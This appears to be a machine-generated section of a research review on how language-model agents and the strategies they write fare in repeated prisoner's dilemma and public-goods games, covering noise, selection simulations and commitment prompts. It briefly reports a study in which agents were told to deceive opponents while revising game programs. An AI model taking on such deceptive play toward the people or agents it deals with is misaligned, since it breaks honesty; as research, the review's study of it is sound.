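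The researchers tested one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Four of the five contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which plan paid more at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk to the equal share at high risk.

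The models also failed to find the best reply to simple partners. A model grouped with five scripted players who never contributed could not reach the target alone, so any units it gave were wasted and its best reply was to give nothing. All five models still contributed something. In groups that mixed two models, giving exactly the equal share left no margin for error. If five players gave 20 units each and the sixth withheld its last 2, the pool ended at 118, 2 short of the target, and everyone's savings were at risk.

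Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate agents copying whichever models earned more. Within one group, the player who contributes least has the highest expected payoff whenever p is below 1, because everyone faces the same risk. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection therefore favoured the smallest contributor, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, an agent's average payoff also depended on how often its groups succeeded. At moderate and high risk, selection then favoured the model that contributed exactly the equal share.

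## Selection among strategies written by language models

Huynh and colleagues measured how live models play and then simulated which of them users would copy. Two other studies applied selection to strategies that a model writes once and that then run as fixed code. Willis and colleagues ran the first in 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 2026 replication used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cooperation rates given earlier for aggressive strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini come from this replication. In both studies, cooperative strategies usually beat aggressive ones when there were no errors, but lost much of their advantage when one move in ten went wrong.

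### From a prompt to a population

Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) under each of three prompt styles. The default prompt described the game and the attitude to adopt. The self-critique prompt then asked the model to list weaknesses in its strategy and rewrite it. The scenario prompt described a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and the model then adapted its plan to the game. Cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperated first and then played something close to tit for tat. Aggressive ones usually defected first.

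Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy ones each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The 12-player Moran process started either with four players of each attitude or with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The replication used 500 runs per condition instead of 100.

A player with the cooperative attitude draws one of the 25 cooperative programs at random for each match, and its copies inherit only the attitude. A program that handles errors unusually well therefore cannot spread at the expense of the other 24. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical behaviour that a prompt produces. The design does not show how well the best program in each batch would have done.

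### What errors cost cooperative strategies

The table shows average payoffs per round when cooperative strategies played one another. The last three rows show the theoretical long-run payoffs of known rules playing copies of themselves.

| Strategies | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
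| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| Tit for tat | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit for tat (q = 1/3) | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 2.89 |

Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even two unconditional cooperators average only 2.89 at this error rate. Under the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies lost a further 0.27 points a round and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's a further 0.82. ChatGPT-4o's average of 2.62 is about what two generous tit-for-tat players would earn if they forgave 18% of defections. Its scenario strategies did as well as generous tit for tat at q = 1/3.

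Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 2.07 is lower than any version of generous tit for tat would earn, since even the least forgiving version, tit for tat itself, earns 2.25. Its programs probably punished defections for longer than tit for tat does. Willis and colleagues estimate that about half of all rounds ended in mutual defection, but the true share must be at most about 42%, because flipped moves leave one player defecting alone in at least 18% of rounds.

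Comparing total payoffs may have contributed. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their own total with the opponent's, whereas ChatGPT-4o's did not. An accidental defection leaves one player behind, and if that player retaliates until the totals are level, it cannot accept the small loss that forgiveness requires. The researchers did not test this explanation. They suggest that the scenario prompt helped because a realistic situation made it easier for the model to recognise a possible accident.

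The comparison with theory is imperfect because the 25 programs played one another rather than copies of themselves, and sound rules can recover poorly from errors when paired with each other. The table may therefore overstate the harm errors do when all agents run the same program.

The two columns may also describe different programs. The replication was meant to follow the same protocol, and it used separate "noise-aware" libraries for the noisy matches. If Willis and colleagues did the same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been told that moves could go wrong when it wrote its weakest cooperative strategies.

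### Which attitude took over

The next table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players. The first row shows what would happen if payoffs made no difference.

| Strategies | Balanced start, no errors | Balanced start, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
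| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| 2026 replication, twelve model-prompt combinations | 2–14% under the default prompt | Higher than without errors in all twelve | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive players did worse than chance in almost every condition. In the replication, they did worse than chance in all twelve combinations, even when they started with two-thirds of the places. From that start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt had the lowest share of aggressive outcomes, at 12%, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 22%.

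Errors removed much of this resistance. From the same start, the aggressive share rose to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4 Mini, still the lowest figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest shares, at 77% with the scenario prompt and 73% with self-critique. According to the replication's text, only these two combinations exceeded the 67% expected by chance, but its results table shows three.

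From a balanced start, errors raised the aggressive share in all twelve combinations. If errors had no effect and each share were equally likely to rise or fall, all twelve would rise only about one time in 4,000. This is strong evidence that errors raise the aggressive share, even where the change for a single model is small.

ChatGPT-4o's default strategies were an exception in the 2025 study. When the majority started out aggressive, errors lowered the aggressive share from 66% to 59%. With 100 runs per condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The published shares for the error-free condition also add up to 102%. In the replication, errors similarly seemed to increase cooperative outcomes for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 runs, but the effect disappeared after 500.

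The payoffs may explain ChatGPT-4o's exception. Without errors, its aggressive strategies scored 1.81 a round against aggressive opponents, while its cooperative strategies scored 1.55. A user facing mostly aggressive agents therefore did best by being aggressive too. With errors, the aggressive strategies scored 1.52 and the cooperative ones 1.69, so the same user did better by cooperating.

### Why errors helped the aggressive strategies

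Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can hide aggression, because a player who cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one may not retaliate.

Their payoff tables suggest another cause. In the noisy matches, aggressive strategies never earned more than cooperative ones against any of the three types of opponent, but they fell less far behind than in matches without noise, so chance decided more of the runs. The table below shows what an aggressive player earned at a balanced start as a percentage of what a cooperative player earned, calculated from the published payoffs.

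| Strategies | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 84% | 88% |
| ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | 88% | 95% |
| ChatGPT-4o, scenario | 83% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 61% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 81% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scenario | 85% | 98% |

In this version of the Moran process, a player that earns 95% as much as another is copied 95% as often. If aggressive players always earned a fraction r of what the others earned, they would take over from 4 of 12 places with probability

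(1 − r^−4)/(1 − r^−12).

This gives 14% at r = 0.84, 27% at r = 0.95 and 32% at r = 0.99. The simulations that started at those ratios produced 14%, 28% and 37%. The ratio changes as the mix of players changes, but its starting value predicts these outcomes well.

By the same formula, with r = 0.95, the probability of an aggressive takeover falls from 27% among 12 players to about 1.4% among 120 players, 40 of whom are aggressive. Chance is much less likely to overcome a small disadvantage in the larger population. The high aggressive shares under noise are therefore poor predictions for a large market.

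A larger population does not prevent aggressive players from taking over when aggression is the best reply to aggression. With ChatGPT-4o's default strategies and no errors, aggressive players in a very large population would earn more than the others once they made up about 76% of it, and would then almost always take over.

The results also depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs. Baek and colleagues give every player some fitness independent of the game and vary the weight of payoffs, starting near zero. Willis and colleagues' simulation has no such setting. If users reliably switched to whichever agent earned more, aggression would disappear more often in the noisy conditions, since it earned less there. If they chose mostly by price or habit, outcomes would be closer to chance.

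### What self-critique changed

Self-critique narrowed the cooperators' advantage mainly by making aggressive strategies less aggressive. When ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies played cooperative ones in games without errors, their payoff rose from 2.09 a round under the default prompt to 2.57 with self-critique. The cooperative strategies' payoff rose much more, from 1.55 to 2.53. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025) attributes the improvement to the aggressive strategies cooperating more. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned about 3 a round under either prompt, so they had little room to improve.

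From a balanced start, ChatGPT-4o's share of aggressive strategies rose from 14% to 19% with self-critique, a difference small enough to be chance. From an aggressive majority, the share fell from 66% to 49%. With self-critique, a cooperative strategy earned 2.53 against an aggressive opponent, while another aggressive strategy earned 2.20, so users no longer had a reason to join the aggressive majority.

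Counting aggressive outcomes also does not show how much milder those outcomes became. The next table gives the average payoff per round in the final population. This is the average of what each attitude earns against itself, weighted by how often that attitude took over from a balanced start.

| | ChatGPT-4o, default | ChatGPT-4o, self-critique | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique |
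|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| 10% of moves flipped | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.10 | 2.07 |

Self-critique did not lower the final payoff for ChatGPT-4o. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it lowered the payoff by 0.35 when there were no errors, largely because the neutral strategies got worse. Two of them earned 2.98 a round under the default prompt and 2.50 with self-critique. Willis and colleagues conclude that self-critique improved aggressive strategies without significantly affecting the others, but their conclusion fits ChatGPT-4o better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

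The replication measured how close the payoffs of aggressive strategies came to those of cooperative ones, on an index where 1 means equal payoffs. The self-critique prompt raised the index for all four models, to 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most values under the other prompts were between 0.45 and 0.82.

Self-critique can have a large effect on selection. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies started from an aggressive majority and there were no errors, the aggressive share was 12% under the default prompt and 59% with self-critique. But the two attitudes were also harder to tell apart with self-critique. The model's cooperative strategies cooperated only 16 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, compared with 56 points under the default prompt.

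With self-critique and no errors, 70% of GPT-5.4 Mini's balanced runs ended all-cooperative, the highest share in the replication. Errors reduced that share by 28 percentage points, the largest drop. A developer who asks a model to improve its strategy should therefore test the result with errors and check payoffs as well as which attitude wins.

Both studies treat the narrower gap as a risk because aggressive strategies become more viable. That concern is strongest when a strategy improves by taking more from its opponents, but most of the improvement in the 2025 results came from taking less. Self-critique also raised the aggressive strategies' scores in a tournament against 11 well-known programs written by people, so the benefit was not limited to opponents from the same library.

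### Labels, libraries and code

The neutral strategies behave much like the cooperative ones. Without errors, ChatGPT-4o's default cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. Against aggressive strategies, the cooperative ones cooperated 37% of the time and the neutral ones 42%. A balanced population, with four strategies of each kind, is therefore closer to eight reciprocators and four aggressors than to three distinct groups.

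The replication reports that cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations from a balanced start without errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt, however, cooperative and neutral strategies each won 49% of runs, which weakens any claim based on which of the two came first. The finding that aggressive players usually won fewer than a third of runs does not depend on the distinction between cooperative and neutral strategies. The studies show how reciprocity fares against aggression, but they provide little evidence on how forgiving a reciprocal rule should be.

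Each combination of model and prompt also has only one library of 75 strategies. Repeating the selection 500 times reduces the standard error to about two percentage points, but only for those 75 strategies.

A mistake in the replication shows that results can depend on the batch of strategies generated. Its first version used incomplete libraries for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 21 strategies for the scenario prompt and seven for self-critique. After the author generated all 75, the most common outcome with self-critique changed from neutral to cooperative. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by collecting 512 strategies per model and attitude for each game, although it studied group games rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Because the replication used only 25 strategies per attitude, its rankings of individual models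 are less reliable than the effect of errors, which appeared in every library.

Differences between models may also come from programming rather than strategy. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o turned both models' strategy descriptions into code, while in the replication each provider's own model did so. If a model describes a forgiving strategy but writes code that never forgives, the simulation tests an unforgiving player. The result is still relevant to a developer who will deploy that code, because the mistake is part of the agent. It is weaker evidence about the strategy the model described, or about the code another programmer would have written from the description.

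The change in who wrote the code also complicates comparisons between model generations. Averaged over the three prompts, errors reduced the cooperative share of outcomes by 13 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the newer model wrote its own code. Across all combinations, the average reduction was about 9 points in the 2025 study and 11 in the replication, so there is no sign that newer models write strategies that tolerate errors better.

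### What mutation could change

Neither simulation includes mutation, so an attitude that disappears can never return. A run that ends with only cooperative agents therefore shows that cooperation won once from a given start, but not that the population could resist aggressive agents that arrived later.

Baek and colleagues simulated 100 players with rare errors and four deterministic rules that respond only to the opponent's last move. A single tit-for-tat player had a 1.3% probability of taking over a population of defectors, slightly more than the 1% expected by chance. But unconditional cooperators could then let defectors back in, and over the long run always defect held the population 62% of the time. Stopping the simulation when tit for tat took over would have shown cooperation succeeding but not its later collapse.

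Mutation can also protect cooperation in larger populations. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated mutation by having players sometimes switch to a random memory-one strategy. They played a game where cooperating gave the other player only slightly more than the cooperator gave up. More frequent switching shortened the periods of cooperation among 100 players. But a population of 1,000 under strong selection cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5% and 5% of players switched each generation.

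Nowak argues that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators gradually become too lenient. In a large population, mutation slows that drift by adding new strategies that keep the mix diverse. Adding mutation to a 12-player simulation would probably make all-cooperative outcomes less lasting, but in a large market it could make them last longer. Errors in Nowak's simulations can be as rare as one move in 10,000, so the simulations do not show whether cooperation would last when one move in ten goes wrong.

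### What rewriting the strategies could change

The programs in both libraries react to an opponent during a match, but no user rewrites a program after seeing which ones succeed. The simulations could therefore overestimate how well cooperation would survive, because aggressive users cannot search the cooperative programs for weaknesses. They could also underestimate it, because cooperative users cannot repair programs that retaliate for too long.

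Models can already do this kind of rewriting. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the source code of opposing programs, or a summary of it, and asked for a program that would beat them. In one version, the model could revise a losing program up to ten times. After 20 cycles, the strategies won an average of about 160 points over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 competition programs written by people.

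Those games were zero-sum, so one player could gain only if the other lost. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a well-chosen reciprocal rule is to cooperate. The same search would also find that reply, and would harm only programs that can be exploited.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let agents revise the programs they had written to play the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, both running Kimi K2, played ten matches of ten rounds each. After each match, they saw each other's code and the results, then wrote new programs for the next one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other agent, and some to use deception where it helped.

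The other two types took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. Over time, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit for tat. When the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers used one model and short matches, and did not test recovery from errors. The results suggest that cooperation can survive rewriting, but whether it does may depend on which agents are already in use.

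## Fixed rules and live language models in the same population

A live model can change its strategy during a match, unlike the programs in the last section. Coded rules and live models will probably meet in the same markets, so a developer needs to know whether a fixed rule can persist among opponents that adapt.

### Twelve kinds of player

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments, six of which mixed ten classic rules with one model from OpenAI and one from Google. Each kind of player started with two copies, making 24 agents, and every agent played every other. The game had the standard payoffs and no execution errors. After each round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the models knew, and no match lasted more than 30 rounds. The version of generous tit for tat in these tournaments forgave 10% of defections.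 Another entrant, a Bayesian program, estimated which of four simple rules its opponent was playing and chose the best reply.

Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the researchers multiplied the number of copies of each player by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many copies of each player were in the fifth phase. The first column covers GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the others cover GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

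| Player | 10% chance of ending, older models | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10%, random player kept in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Bayesian program | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI model | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
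| Google model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three other rules together | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Generous tit for tat kept both copies in the ordinary 10% and 25% tournaments, but this is weak evidence of its strength because rounding hides moderate differences in score. A player with two copies normally keeps exactly two unless it scores at least 12% above the average or 13% below it, so a rule could beat the average by 10% in every phase and gain no copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25% chance of ending as an equilibrium "sweet spot" because the population barely changed. Rounding is a simpler explanation, especially as even the random player kept both copies.

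The changes at 10% are larger but hard to interpret. Win-stay, lose-shift tripled its numbers among the older models and gained nothing among the newer ones. Each condition had only one run, so some of this could be chance. Generous tit for tat also had few accidental defections to forgive. The two newer models defected after mutual cooperation in about 0.8% of cases, similar to a low error rate, so most ten-round matches would contain no such defection.

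### When the game is too short for reciprocity

The result at 75% is much clearer. Matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so δ was 0.25, far below the 1/2 that even grim trigger needs to deter defection. Against tit for tat, a constant defector would average 5.33 points a match and a cooperator 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves and took 16 of the 24 places. Suspicious tit for tat, which opens with a defection, took the rest.

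GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and was gone by the third phase. It rarely forgave exploitation, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as too trusting. On the few occasions when a match continued after an opponent had exploited it, it cooperated again only 17% of the time. It failed because it opened with cooperation in games that usually ended before it could retaliate. Tit for tat and generous tit for tat also opened with cooperation and disappeared in the same phase.

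A model that takes the ending probability into account has an advantage here over a rule that ignores it. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 85% at a 10% chance of ending to 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini was also given the probability, but its rate stayed at about 87% and then rose, so a model that can adapt will not necessarily do so. A developer could also give a coded rule the same protection by adding one line that makes it defect when the expected game is too short.

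Average scores would have hidden most of this. Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move over the whole tournament and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17, but GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, when many opponents still cooperated. Gemini's also includes the later phases, when nearly everyone defected.

### Forgiveness that varies with the company

In one tournament, the researchers kept a random player in the population even when selection would have removed it. Both models forgave more there than in the ordinary 10% tournament. The table shows how often each model cooperated right after being exploited, next to the largest constant q that deters a one-off defection in games of that length.

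| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Largest safe q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | 26% |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 10%, random player kept in | 23.4% | 11.0% | 26% |
| 10%, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 26% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the increase as an adaptation to noise, at least for Gemini. Their population counts make this doubtful, because the ordinary tournament and the one that kept the random player in each included six copies of that player in total over the five phases. The rest of the population differed more. The Bayesian program, which rarely forgives, grew to seven copies in the ordinary tournament but only four in the other. The models may have been responding to that difference, or the increase may be due to chance.

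The last row comes from the seventh tournament, which started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and random play. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 62.6% of exploitations, well above the safe limit, and still grew from four copies to five. GPT-4o mini forgave less and fell to three. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each. A very forgiving player could do well in this group because the other players mostly cooperated, and the three models did so 93% to 96% of the time. The forgiveness rates are also averages across all opponents, and a model may forgive a usually cooperative partner far more readily than a persistent defector.

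These models are all old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would behave. GPT-4o mini's rate also tripled between two tournaments with the same ending probability, which again suggests that a rate inferred from one set of opponents may not hold against others.

### A field of 240 classic strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. Some games lasted exactly 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies. Part of their evidence is the number of wins. This measure favours players who outscore their opponents, but tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent in a match.

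When the opponent switched strategy mid-game in the test mentioned earlier, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants.

The study is weak evidence for either result. Its introduction describes models as slower to adapt than people, but in its results they adapt faster, and the main text does not name the models. The payoffs also look too high. After the switch, the model reportedly cooperated in 66.8% of rounds and earned 4.01 a round, but a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3.66, even against an opponent that never defects.

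### Agents with a commitment to cooperate

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested in *SODE* whether a few firmly cooperative agents would make the others more cooperative. They used groups of five agents that all ran the same model. Every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing when the game would end, and the group repeated this over further episodes. Agents saw past episodes only as unlabelled records, so they could not recognise earlier partners.

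The researchers used a prompt to commit none, two or all five of the agents in a group to cooperation. The prompt told them to cooperate by default, treat an occasional defection as a mistake, retaliate briefly if necessary and keep cooperating in the final rounds. The other agents received no such instruction. In the table, the first column of figures compares these other agents in groups with two committed members and groups with none. The second compares committed agents in mixed groups with those in fully committed groups.

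| Model | Change in the others' cooperation (percentage points) | Change in committed agents' own cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 | −23.5 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated nine percentage points more on average when committed agents were present, while the two models without this step cooperated about ten points less. This may be because committed cooperation can only encourage a partner that responds to how others treat it. In a separate test against computer opponents, the reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with generous strategies than with extortionate ones, while the other two models treated both alike. Olmo also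 fits this explanation, since it barely distinguished the two kinds of opponent and hardly changed when committed agents joined.

Jung and colleagues report how often the committed agents cooperated in these groups but not what they earned, so it is unclear whether commitment raised their earnings. With the standard payoffs, a rise of nine percentage points in a partner's cooperation is worth roughly 0.3 points a round. A player gives up 1 or 2 points each round it cooperates. The uncommitted agents could share the benefit without giving up those points, so the committed ones may well have earned less than their neighbours.

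The second column also shows that a prompt does not determine behaviour the way code does. The prompt allowed brief retaliation, so some decline in cooperation was to be expected in a mixed group, but Gemma's committed agents cooperated nearly a quarter less. These were small models, and larger ones may follow such an instruction more consistently.

### Steady partners and changing ones

Most of this theory assumes that two players meet again. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without that assumption in *CoopEval*, a benchmark that keeps the models and games the same and changes the arrangement under which the models play. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All were instructed to maximise their own points. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game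 and a pricing game called the traveller's dilemma.

In one-shot games, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly always. The researchers then tried these arrangements:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round. One version showed a partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.
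- Under mediation, players could let a third party choose their moves according to a published plan that depended on who else had delegated.
- Under contracts, players could agree on payments to one another that depended on their actions.

In the last two arrangements, the models themselves proposed and voted on the plans or contracts. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

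| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma (2 players) | Public goods (3 players) | All four games after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 36% | 10% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

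Changing partners roughly halved the gain from repetition, and the fuller record reduced it further, although the theory suggests that the record should help. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with the fuller record if players use standings like those in contrite tit for tat. To judge whether a partner's past defection was justified, a player must know the standing of the player it punished. Only the fuller record reveals that standing, and the models used this information poorly when they had it.

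The language models also handled simple histories badly. When given reputation information, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history. They defected at least 80% of the time against a partner that had just defected. One defection could therefore spread, because models that punished it acquired bad records too. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, payoffs fell from 54% to 32% of the cooperative level as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, although more expected rounds should make cooperation easier to sustain.

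Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that some arrangements are easier for a model to understand. A contract states how each action changes the payoffs, whereas a player reading a history has to work out what it implies. The results from *SODE* are consistent with this. When Jung and colleagues gave models a stranger's reputation as a single score with a short history, reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. The two papers used different models and games, so the comparison is only suggestive. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular designs, and that reputation might have worked better if the agents could have agreed on how to judge a defection.

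A coded rule might have an advantage here, because it can calculate standings in three steps without interpretation. It would still need partners who judged defections in the same way. Contracts and mediation would be harder for a rule like tit for tat, which has no procedure for evaluating a contract or deciding whether to delegate to a mediator, so a developer would have to add one.

### Selection among live models

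Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and applied 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. In one-shot games, this switching removed what little cooperation there was. In repeated games, it raised average payoffs from 59% to 99% of the cooperative level.

Repeated play reversed the effect because partners could retaliate. Against the population that selection produced, GPT-4o would have earned only 64% of the cooperative payoff, and Qwen3-30B 62%. As models like these lost users, the remaining models met better partners and earned more. All six models played to maximise their own points, so none of this depended on concern for others.

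The simulation does not show that the resulting cooperation would last. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, and a population that started closer to it might have stayed there. The simulation also had no mutation, and none of the six entrants was built to exploit the others.

### Imitation in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports a much less favourable result. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and a collective or selfish attitude. The models wrote the agents' strategies in advance rather than playing live. The agents played in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds, and saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

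After four games, each user compared earnings with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
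|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk (at least half must contribute) | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games. The same pattern appeared when agents played 16 games per generation instead of four. Larger groups also still did worse when the researchers made users more or less responsive to payoffs.

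Small groups sometimes had good outcomes despite selfish users. In the common resource game with groups of four, 44% of users were selfish and welfare reached 91%. Most of the selfish users used Gemini, whose selfish strategies were more likely to cooperate in the first round than those of the other models. The attitude in the prompt therefore does not reliably predict how the resulting program behaves.

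### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include a public goods game in which a player who contributes one unit gets 0.5 back. *CoopEval* used three players, and the smaller groups of Willis and colleagues had four. When the game was repeated, selection brought payoffs to 99% of the cooperative level in *CoopEval* and 65% in the study by Willis and colleagues. Since the incentive to withhold a contribution is the same in both, something else must explain most of the gap.

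One possible explanation is that the live models and the frozen strategies had different information. The live models were given each partner's past actions but not which round would be the last. The frozen strategies were given only a total, along with the game's length of 20 rounds, and the selfish ones nearly always defected in the final round.

Users also copied different things in the two studies. In *CoopEval*, a user who switched got another live model with the same instruction to maximise its own points. In the larger study, a user copied a model and an attitude but not a particular program, so good programs could not spread on their own merits, as in the 12-player simulations. Random changes kept bringing selfish users back, and payoffs had only a weak effect on imitation. A user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest only 73% of the time, compared with 50% if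 they had earned the same.

These differences cannot explain the fall from 65% to 4% when groups grew from 4 to 64, because the strategies and the copying procedure stayed the same. Larger groups weaken cooperation by changing the payoffs. With 64 players, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.03 to the contributor. Retaliation is also weaker, because a player who stops contributing in protest lowers every other member's payoff by 0.5 in a group of four but by only 0.03 in a group of 64. The loss falls on cooperators and defectors alike, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the whole punishment falls on the player who defected.

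Cooperators are also less likely to benefit from being grouped together when groups are large. If 90% of users are collective, 66% of random groups of four have no selfish members, and users in those groups can earn more than users in other groups. With groups of 64, only about one in 850 would have no selfish members. Willis and colleagues say this is probably why collective users survived in small groups.

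In the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, larger groups also meant fewer groups. The 512 users could form 128 groups of four at a time but only 8 groups of 64, so both the larger size and the smaller number of groups worked against cooperation.

A fixed reciprocal rule is therefore more likely to work in a market of many two-party relationships than in one large pool with anonymous users. Where a large pool is unavoidable, contracts look more promising than retaliation, because a payment can target the player who defected. In *CoopEval*, contracts were the only arrangement whose results did not worsen between the two-player prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. Neither study tested contracts with more than three players.

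## Opponents trained against a fixed cooperator

An opponent can learn the best reply to a fixed agent by training against it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models withstand such an opponent. They froze one model's weights and trained a second model against it, using reinforcement learning to maximise the second model's own reward.

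### A game with private information

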